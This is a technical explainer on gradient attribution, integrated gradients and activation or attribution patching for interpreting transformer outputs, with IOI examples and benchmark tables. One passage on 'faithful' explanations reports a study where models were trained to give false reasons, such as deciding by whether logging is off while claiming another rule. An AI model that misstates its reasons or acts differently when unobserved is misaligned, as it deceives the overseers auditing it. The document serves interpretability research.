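# Gradient attribution and relevance patching for explaining language model outputs

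## What attribution measures, and how it differs from intervening and from reading activations

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much each piece of a language model's input, or each of its internal parts, contributed to a particular output. Each piece or part gets an attribution score, calculated from gradients, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to quantities inside the model. A single backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training, computes all the gradients. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) proposed relevance patching, a variant that keeps this procedure but replaces the gradient with coefficients from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation.

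Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. They estimate how much each internal part of a model affects its output. Changing a part and rerunning the model gives more direct evidence of its effect, but a large model has billions of parts, too many to test this way. Attribution is used in place of these experiments, so the natural test of an attribution score is how well it predicts the experiment's result.

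### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a score to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer starts by looking up a vector of numbers for each token, its embedding. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have done much of this work, the vector has 768 entries. It forms the start of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Layers alternate between attention and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream that enters the $\ell$-th pair of layers, then, leaving normalisation aside,

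$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the final stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added. This is why it makes sense to ask how much each addition contributed to the output.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads that work side by side; GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. At every position a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ determines an attention weight,

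$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of these vectors and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, with $W_O$ a fourth learned matrix. Queries and keys determine where the head takes information from. Values and $W_O$ determine what it copies.

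An MLP processes each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The neurons are the entries of the vector that $\sigma$ outputs. Modern transformers also normalise the stream before each attention layer and each MLP. Layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The division complicates attribution because the divisor depends on the whole vector. Analysts often treat the divisor as a constant for the input at hand, which makes the operation linear.

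At the last position, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an unembedding matrix to get a logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP layer and the embedding (again with the last divisor held constant). A component is any internal part that a method can score: a head, an MLP layer, a neuron, a learned feature or a position in the residual stream. Its activation is the vector it produces on a given input.

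### A sentence with two names, and the number to explain

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They called this task indirect object identification (IOI), and later work on attribution has used it heavily. Over 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small ranked the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time. On Wang and colleagues' account, some heads detect the repetition at the second "John", and others pass that signal to the last position, where it reduces attention to "John". "Name mover" heads at the last position then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and head within the layer), lower the score of the correct name.

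An attribution method explains a single number, called the output metric. For IOI, this is usually the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John). It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

The main argument for using a logit difference is that it cancels what the two answers share. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, imagine a head that raises the logit of every name. Such a head matters to the sentence but does not help choose between Mary and John, so the subtraction removes its effect. Contrastive attribution applies the same idea to explain why a model predicted "has" rather than "have". However, scores for a logit difference do not explain why the model predicted a name at all.

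The logit difference also suits the residual stream, which sums the outputs of the model's components. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by one, which adds one to the IOI metric whatever the other components do. Probabilities change less regularly. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that adding two to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the correct name started with an average probability of 0.03, so changing a single head could lower it by at most 0.03. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, which was too small to distinguish from noise, but they detected the head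 when they used the logit difference.

The logit difference has a known weakness. Suppose a model strongly favours "John" over "Mary" on some prompt, and an experimenter crudely damages the model, making its predictions more even. The logit of "John" falls, so the difference ("Mary" minus "John") rises, and the damage appears to have increased the model's support for "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They also recommend computing several metrics, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

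### What an activation contains and what the model uses

Attribution estimates how the metric would change if an activation, such as the output of a head at the last position of the IOI sentence, had some other value, without actually changing it. An intervention makes the change and measures the effect. A representation readout is a tool for finding out what information the activation contains.

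Three readouts are common. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a property such as verb tense from an activation. The logit lens multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix to show which tokens the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and try to attach a meaning to each.

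An activation can contain information that doesn't affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the algebra for an MLP layer, which two neurons are enough to illustrate. Suppose the layer contributes the sum of its two neurons, $a_1 + a_2$, to the metric and has no other effect. The neurons take the values (3, 1) on one prompt and (1, 3) on another. The difference $a_1 - a_2$ is +2 on the first prompt and −2 on the second, so a probe can tell the prompts apart perfectly. The sum is 4 on both, so swapping the layer's whole activation for its value on the other prompt doesn't change the metric. The two activations differ only along the direction (1, −1), which lies in the null space of the output matrix. The matrix multiplies this direction to zero, so later layers never receive it. A gradient score is correctly zero here, because the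 gradient is (1, 1), the change in activation is (−2, +2), and their dot product is zero.

Trained networks do carry information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders, of a design older than the transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense from the simplest encoder with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for an encoder trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy dropped to about 60% in encoders that started with random ones. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties from the representations of BERT, an early transformer, and measured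 how much word prediction got worse. The size of this effect did not correlate with how well a probe could recover the property.

More recently, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared a probe directly with gradients in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They used a truthfulness probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They split the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe and once by the gradient of the model's True/False logit difference. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting those shared features flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. In a stricter test, which chose features on half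 the data and measured their effect on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only features 8.5%. This smaller gap suggests that the probe-only features also affected the model's answers.

Models differ in how closely the information that can be read from their activations matches the information they use. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that in two Llama models, the directions encoding a concept's parent category also influence word prediction fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, the category is often just as easy to read from the activations, but the directions have only weak control over the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects, where replacing certain middle-layer tokens changes the count even though probes recover little count information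 from them. Failing to decode information from a component is therefore poor evidence that the component is irrelevant.

### Activation patching and its cost

The standard intervention is activation patching. It needs a second prompt, the patch prompt, which resembles the original prompt but calls for a different answer. For the IOI sentence one can change a single word, to "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the answer becomes "John". The experimenter runs the model on the patch prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the original prompt and records the metric. In a third run, again on the original prompt, the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the saved value and lets all later layers recompute. The change in the metric is the component's effect. In Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' notation,

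$$c(n) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{original}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x_{\text{original}})\big)\Big],$$

where $n$ is the component, $\mathcal{M}$ the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the output metric, $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ the forced replacement, and the average runs over many prompt pairs. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the patch prompt, and that replacing one name mover head brings it down to 1.4. The effect is −2.1, or 30% of the distance between the prompts.

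Patching measures different things depending on the prompt pair. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the heads that detect the repeated name with output from sentences that had different names in the same places. The metric hardly changed, but it fell sharply when they used sentences that altered the information about the repeated name's position. Comparing the two patches shows that these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name stood, rather than which name it was.

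The direction of copying also matters. Putting patch-prompt activations into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while putting original activations into the patch run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate this. If an output requires both A and B, breaking either one has an effect but restoring one alone has none. If either input is enough, the results reverse. GPT-2 small contains something close to the either-or case. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. A component can therefore have a small patching effect even if it contributes heavily to the answer in an ordinary run.

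The effect of a patch also depends on how much of the model one replaces. In the earlier example, the two neurons had values (3, 1) and (1, 3). Replacing only the first gives (1, 1), and the layer's contribution drops from 4 to 2. Replacing only the second gives (3, 3), and the contribution rises to 6. Replacing both leaves it at 4, so each neuron has a large effect although the layer as a whole has none. Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to IOI. Patching a single direction inside that layer changed the output as though the direction carried the position of the names. They think the patch activates a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, and they regard at least some such findings as illusions. They consider patches to the residual stream less prone to this problem. Patching is a good standard for judging attribution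 methods, but its results also need interpreting.

Patching also takes more computation, because every component needs its own forward pass. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small need 144 patched runs per prompt pair, plus one run on each unaltered prompt, which is manageable. For neurons in a large model, it is not. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each of them would take 2.7 billion forward passes. Attribution patching estimates all their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank the components and then patch the top ones, which catches components that the estimate overrates. They are more concerned about components that the estimate wrongly scores near zero,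 because this check misses them.

### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" to mean different things for attribution scores, circuits and a model's own explanations. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call relevance patching more faithful than attribution patching, meaning that its scores correlate better with the effects that activation patching measures. "Agreement with patching" is a plainer name for this.

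Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to describe a circuit, a subset of components that is supposed to produce a behaviour. They left the MLP layers intact and replaced the output of attention heads outside their 26-head circuit with average activations, a form of ablation. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the full model's logit difference that remains, here 87%. A circuit with high faithfulness can still be incomplete. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference without the backup heads and negative heads, which the model uses. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also use this sense when they compare circuits, so "faithfulness" has more than one meaning in their paper.

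A model's verbal explanation is faithful when the reason it states is the one that determined its output. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained models to make decisions by a hidden rule. Some learned to state the true rule, some to give no reason, and some to state a false rule confidently. A model of the last kind might decide based on whether logging is switched off, but say it decided based on whether the user has access to tools. That explanation is unfaithful no matter how well attribution scores agree with patching, and an auditor needs the scores most when a model gives false explanations like this.

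## Scoring input tokens: gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients

A token is a discrete symbol and has no derivative, so gradient methods score input tokens through their embeddings, which can vary continuously. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the embeddings of the tokens in a prompt, each with $d$ entries, and let $F$ be the output metric, such as logit(Mary) − logit(John), as a function of all of them. One backward pass gives a gradient for every token:

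$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each entry of $g_i$ is the rate at which the metric changes when the matching entry of the embedding changes slightly.

The oldest method, gradient saliency, scores a token by the size of its gradient, $\lVert g_i \rVert$. Simonyan and colleagues introduced it in 2013 for image classifiers, with pixels in place of tokens. Gradient times input instead uses the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates it by analogy with linear models, where practitioners multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. The product is also a linear estimate of how far the metric would fall if the token's embedding were set to zero.

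The same paper introduced integrated gradients (IG). This method needs a baseline, a second set of embeddings $x'$ that stands for the absence of input. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual prompt, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

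In practice one replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points, which takes $m$ backward passes. If $F$ is linear, the gradient is the same at every point, and IG from a baseline of zeros equals gradient times input. With this baseline, the two methods can differ only when the gradient changes along the path.

### From a vector to one score per token

All three methods combine $d$ numbers for each token into one score, and the way they are combined can reverse the ranking of tokens. Suppose $d = 2$. Token A has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (1, −2), and token B has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (0.5, 0.5). The L1 norm of the gradient, which adds up the absolute values of its entries, gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding gives A a score of 2 − 2 = 0 and B a score of 1. Taking the absolute value of each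 product before adding gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 1, so A ranks first again.

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu et al., 2026) proves that the L2 norm of the gradient gives the largest change in the metric that a small nudge of fixed length can cause in any direction. The dot product measures sensitivity only along the direction from the embedding towards zero. Token A's gradient is large but perpendicular to its embedding, so shrinking the embedding slightly does not change the metric. The dot product also has a sign, so in the IOI sentence it can separate a token that favours "Mary" from one that favours "John". The norm is never negative and shows only that a token matters.

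Researchers also use different norms. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm because, unlike the plain L2 norm, both are additive, so the scores of a word's tokens sum to a score for the word. For IG, only the signed sum over dimensions (the dot product in the formula above) keeps the method's main mathematical guarantee.

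### Saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues motivated IG with a function of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x).$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, and it would be 0 if $x$ were 0, so the input matters. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, so gradient saliency and gradient times input both give a score of 0.

IG averages the gradient along the whole path from a baseline of 0 to the input of 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. The accuracy of a numerical estimate depends on the number of steps. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradient is 1 at two of them, so the estimate is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 25 points it is 0.96.

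Gradients also shrink when the metric is a probability close to 0 or 1. If a model has only two candidate answers and their logit difference is $D$, the probability of the first is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-D})$, and its gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of $D$. That factor is 0.25 at $D = 0$ but only about 0.03 at $D = 3.5$. It scales every token's gradient equally, so the ranking of tokens doesn't change. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can erase one token's score and leave another's intact.

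*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) makes the general objection that a gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what would happen if a word were missing. The gradient predicts this only if the model is roughly linear between the inputs with and without the word, and ordinary training does nothing to make it so.

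### Completeness

The guarantee that IG offers is completeness: the scores of all the tokens add up to the difference between the metric on the prompt and the metric on the baseline,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $\varphi(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the metric at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. By the chain rule,

$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big).$$

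Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the IG scores. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives $\varphi(1) - \varphi(0)$, which is $F(x) - F(x')$.

Completeness can be used to check whether there were enough steps. In the saturation example, five steps are too few because the attributions total 0.8 while the output changed by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the change in output, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model.

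The check doesn't show whether the method has divided the total correctly. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), IG attributes the whole change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the straight path. The Shapley method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over all orders, gives each of them 1/2. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the methods "somewhat subjective".

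The argument for the straight line is that, although any path from baseline to input satisfies completeness, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, accepts this and several later proofs as a reason to treat IG as the standard path method. It adds that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice of IG still rests on assumptions.

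### The choice of baseline

For images, a black picture is a reasonable "no input" baseline. Text has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of baseline can change the result completely. If the metric is linear, the gradients for tokens A and B from the earlier example stay fixed. With a baseline of zeros, A scores 0 and B scores 1. With a baseline of (1, 1) for both tokens, A scores (1, 0) · (1, −2) = 1 and B scores 0. The total is 1 in both cases, but the ranking is reversed. More generally, any token whose embedding equals its baseline scores zero, however much the model depends on it.

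Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a baseline that produces a near-zero output and carries no signal. For text they chose zero vectors, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, though they acknowledged that a zero vector is not a valid input to a text model. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports IG scores with no discernible pattern and speculates that the zero baseline was the cause. Other possible baselines are the average embedding and the embedding of a special token, such as the unknown-word token or the padding token that fills out short texts. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes padding as the usual choice.

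The argument against a padding baseline is that the padding token's embedding may be meaningless. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that an untrained padding vector could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. For models like BERT, the mask token is a better candidate, because the model learns during training to fill in masks that replace random words. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's outputs on texts made up entirely of mask tokens or entirely of padding tokens. At a length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding. If the output on a real text were 2.0, its scores would add up to 1.93 from the mask baseline and 0.88 from the padding baseline. At a length of one token, neither baseline was neutral, with outputs of 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding.

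Most current language models predict the next token and have no mask token, which Madsen and colleagues take as a reason to train models differently. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to reconstruct texts in which mask tokens hide a random share of the words. It therefore learns to treat the mask as "no information at this position", and IG with the mask as baseline measures how the output changes between that state and the actual token. Madsen and colleagues argue that zero vectors and padding have no such meaning in a next-token model, so its response to them is extrapolation.

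The argument is convincing about the baseline but weaker about the path. During training, a position holds either a word or a mask, never an embedding partway between the two, so most points on the path are still unfamiliar to the model. For models without a mask token, the two remaining options are zero vectors and padding. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared them on Google's Gemma-2-2B. In all six tasks, integrated gradients identified the important part of the prompt more often with zero vectors than with padding.

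### When the output is a long text

A model computes new logits for each token it writes, so one can score the prompt separately for every output token and get a grid of scores. Sundararajan and colleagues did this in 2017 for a pre-transformer English-to-German translation system and found that the attribution for "und" went mostly to "and", and that for "Morgen" mostly to "morning". The number of backward passes grows with the length of the answer, so a 500-token answer with 100 IG steps per token needs 50,000.

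The alternative is to add up the output tokens' probabilities first and explain the sum. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) measures how much one sentence of a model's reasoning influences a later one. It sums the probabilities of all the tokens in the later sentence, takes the gradient of that sum with respect to the earlier sentence's embeddings, and uses the gradient's norm as the score. This takes one backward pass for each later sentence.

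When the scores explain a sum over several output tokens, a prompt token's signed score for the sum is the sum of its signed scores for each output token, but gradient norms do not add up this way. If a prompt token has the gradient (1, 0) for one output token and (−1, 0) for the next, each norm is 1 and the norm for the pair is 0. Summing log-probabilities instead of probabilities also gives more weight to unlikely output tokens. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so the gradient for an output token with a probability of 0.01 is multiplied by 100.

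In a long output, an input token can also affect later text indirectly, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A word in the question may determine the first sentence of the answer, and that sentence may determine the rest. Gradients calculated with the finished text held fixed leave out this influence, because choosing each token is a discrete step with no derivative. Nikankin and colleagues deal with this by working backwards from the last reasoning step. They find the steps that influenced it most, then the steps that influenced those, and so on.

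The logit difference is also harder to use when many continuations would be acceptable, as in translation. *Jacobian Scopes* offers scores that need no target word. Let $y$ be the final vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W$, and let $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ be the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the $t$-th token's embedding. For a chosen direction $v$, the influence of the token is

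$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2.$$

Computing all of $J_t$ would take one backward pass for each entry of $y$, but $v^\top J_t$ takes a single pass for all tokens together. Liu and colleagues define three scores by their choice of $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the target word's row of $W$. The result is the gradient norm of that word's logit, so this is gradient saliency under another name.
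- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole distribution of next-token probabilities $p$ the most. This is the leading eigenvector of $W^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ scales up all the logits and sharpens the prediction, so the score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope traced "world" in a translation of Dante to the single word "mondo". It spread the influence over a phrase where the Italian had no word-for-word equivalent.

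### Tests on language models

One direct test of these scores uses sentences in which the important word is known. Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 natural sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, as in "The officers that love the skater smile". The important word was the subject, here "officers", and the metric was the logit difference between the two verb forms. They compared gradient scores with three methods that divide the logit itself among the tokens. ALTI-Logit follows the contributions of attention layers back through the residual stream but does not trace MLP outputs any further. The other two are versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. The one labelled LRP treats attention weights as constants, unlike AttnLRP. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

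| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

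The gradient norm ties for first place on BERT base and is barely better than chance on the two Llama models. Gradient times input is close to chance on GPT-2 small and not far above chance on Llama. Its sign did not help either. When Arras and colleagues counted tokens with positive scores as "subject" and the rest as "not subject", they classified 50% to 61% of tokens correctly, compared with 50% for random scores.

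The expected answers come from grammar and an automatic parser, so an accurate method would look wrong if the model relied on some other cue. That cannot explain the gradient's poor results on Llama, since AttnLRP found the subject in 88% of the same sentences. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differs between model families. They left out IG, partly because an ordinary user has no ground truth for choosing its baseline and number of steps.

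Ye and colleagues included IG in a test of whether attribution can find the decisive example in a prompt. In one task, the model sees examples such as "a a" becoming "a a a a", which fits both "add two tokens" and "double the number of tokens". Only one example, "t t t" becoming "t t t t t", shows that the rule is "add two tokens". Each example's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and a method succeeds if the decisive example is among the two highest-scoring of the ten in the prompt, which happens 20% of the time by chance. Ye and colleagues built six tasks with 360 questions each, fine-tuned six models to solve them, and kept only the questions that the models answered correctly.

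The gradient norm was the best of the three methods in most of the six tasks, and integrated gradients was the worst in all of them. The gradient methods also tended to do worse in larger models, in a set that included two sizes of Llama 2 and three of Gemma 2. Asking the model which example had been most informative worked better as models grew, but this doesn't help when the model's answer is false. On Gemma-2-2B, as the number of examples in the prompt rose from 10 to 100, the gradient methods held steady or improved, while asking the model worked less well.

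Two features of the design complicate these results. First, the decisive example did not always matter to the model. In a task where the rule was to pick a letter either by its position or because it was the odd one out, Gemma-2-2B chose by position by default. Without the decisive example, it got 98% of the questions right when position was the correct rule and 0.5% when it was not. Erasing the example should therefore have an effect in only about half the questions. If erasure does no better than chance on the other half, its expected top-two score is about 60%, close to the 58.2% it scored. A gradient method that fails to identify the example when it has no effect may be describing the model accurately.

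Second, the comparison put IG at a disadvantage because IG explained only the probability of the right answer, while the other methods explained the difference in probability between the right answer and the answer under the wrong rule. Ye and colleagues suggest another reason for IG's weakness. A path from zero to "excellent" might pass through meanings like "decent" and "good", but a prompt full of examples may no longer define the same task when it is scaled partway to zero.

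Liu and colleagues also found that IG did worse than other methods in a deletion test. They replaced the top-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct next token, over 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. A more negative score is better. On LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage, the combined score for Llama-3.2 3B was −0.23 for random deletion, −0.67 for IG, −1.12 for gradient times input, −1.16 for Semantic Scope and −1.17 for both Fisher and Temperature Scopes. IG's deficit depended on the model. On Qwen2.5 3B, it tied with gradient times input at −1.39, and Temperature Scope scored best at −1.55. Fisher and Temperature Scopes generally matched or beat the methods that use the target word, but mostly by small margins.

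Gradients look much better on Llama-3.2 in the deletion test than in the subject-verb test. The subject-verb test requires a method to place a particular word in the top two, while the deletion test rewards any set of tokens whose loss hurts the prediction. Deletion tests also have the general weakness of using unnatural inputs, in this case zero vectors, so part of the fall may come from damage to the prompt. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as local, linear estimates and warn that the first tokens of a text can score highly because attention heads habitually attend to them regardless of their content.

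When Nikankin and colleagues scored whole reasoning steps, the choice of gradient method made little difference. They searched for the smallest set of steps from which a model could still reach the right answer, trying to remove the lowest-ranked steps first. For a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the MATH-500 problems, the search kept an average of 27.8% of steps with plain gradients, 29.2% with gradient times input and 26.1% with IG, which used five integration steps and the average token embedding as its baseline. Using another language model's ranking left 41.6%, but removing steps in random order left only 30.0%, and the share varied between problems with a standard deviation of about 14 points. The search tests every removal and undoes the harmful ones, so even a poor ranking can leave few steps. The similar results are therefore weak evidence that the three methods agree about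 which steps matter. Nikankin and colleagues kept the plain gradient for their other experiments because IG's small advantage did not justify the extra computation.

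## Estimating the effect of patching with one backward pass

Attribution patching (AtP) avoids the separate runs that activation patching requires by treating the model as linear around the original prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes the method, which came out of a project at Anthropic in early 2022.

### Derivation

Take one component $n$ and one prompt pair. Let $f(a)$ be the output metric when the model runs on the original prompt with $n$'s activation set to $a$. The activation is $a_{\text{orig}}$ on the original prompt and $a_{\text{patch}}$ on the patch prompt, and $\Delta = a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{orig}}$. Patching measures $f(a_{\text{patch}}) - f(a_{\text{orig}})$, which a Taylor expansion writes as

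$$f(a_{\text{patch}}) - f(a_{\text{orig}}) = \Delta \cdot \nabla f(a_{\text{orig}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta + \dots,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. In the notation used earlier for activation patching, the estimate is

$$\hat{c}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{original}})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x_{\text{original}}}\right].$$

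Setting an activation to the value it already has changes nothing, so $\nabla f(a_{\text{orig}})$ is the gradient from an ordinary run. One backward pass therefore gives the gradients for all components. Each gradient includes every path from the component to the output, just as a patch can affect the output through all later layers.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the patch prompt and save the activations.
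2. Run it on the original prompt, save the activations and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric and save its gradient with respect to each activation.
4. For each component, subtract the original activation from the patch activation and take the dot product with the gradient.

The experimenter then averages the scores over many prompt pairs. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, so attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

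A linear estimate suits the logit difference better than a probability, since most patching effects are, as Heimersheim and Nanda observe, linear in logits.

### A two-component example

Suppose two components have single-number activations $a$ and $b$, and the metric is

$$F = a + b + 2ab.$$

Products like $ab$ are common in transformers, since an attention head multiplies values by attention weights. Suppose both activations are 1 on the original prompt, where the metric is 4, and 0 on the patch prompt, where the metric is 0. The gradient is $(1 + 2b,\ 1 + 2a)$, which is (3, 3) on the original prompt. Patching changes each activation by −1, so each component scores −3.

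| Activation replaced | Metric afterwards | True change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ only | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| $b$ only | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| both | 0 | −4 | −6 |

The estimate is exact for each single replacement, because $F$ is linear in each activation when the other is fixed. The sum of the two scores is wrong for the joint replacement because it leaves out the interaction term, $2\,\Delta a\,\Delta b = 2$. When copying in the other direction, the sum underestimates the joint effect. At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), so the scores for restoring the two activations sum to 2, but restoring both raises the metric by 4.

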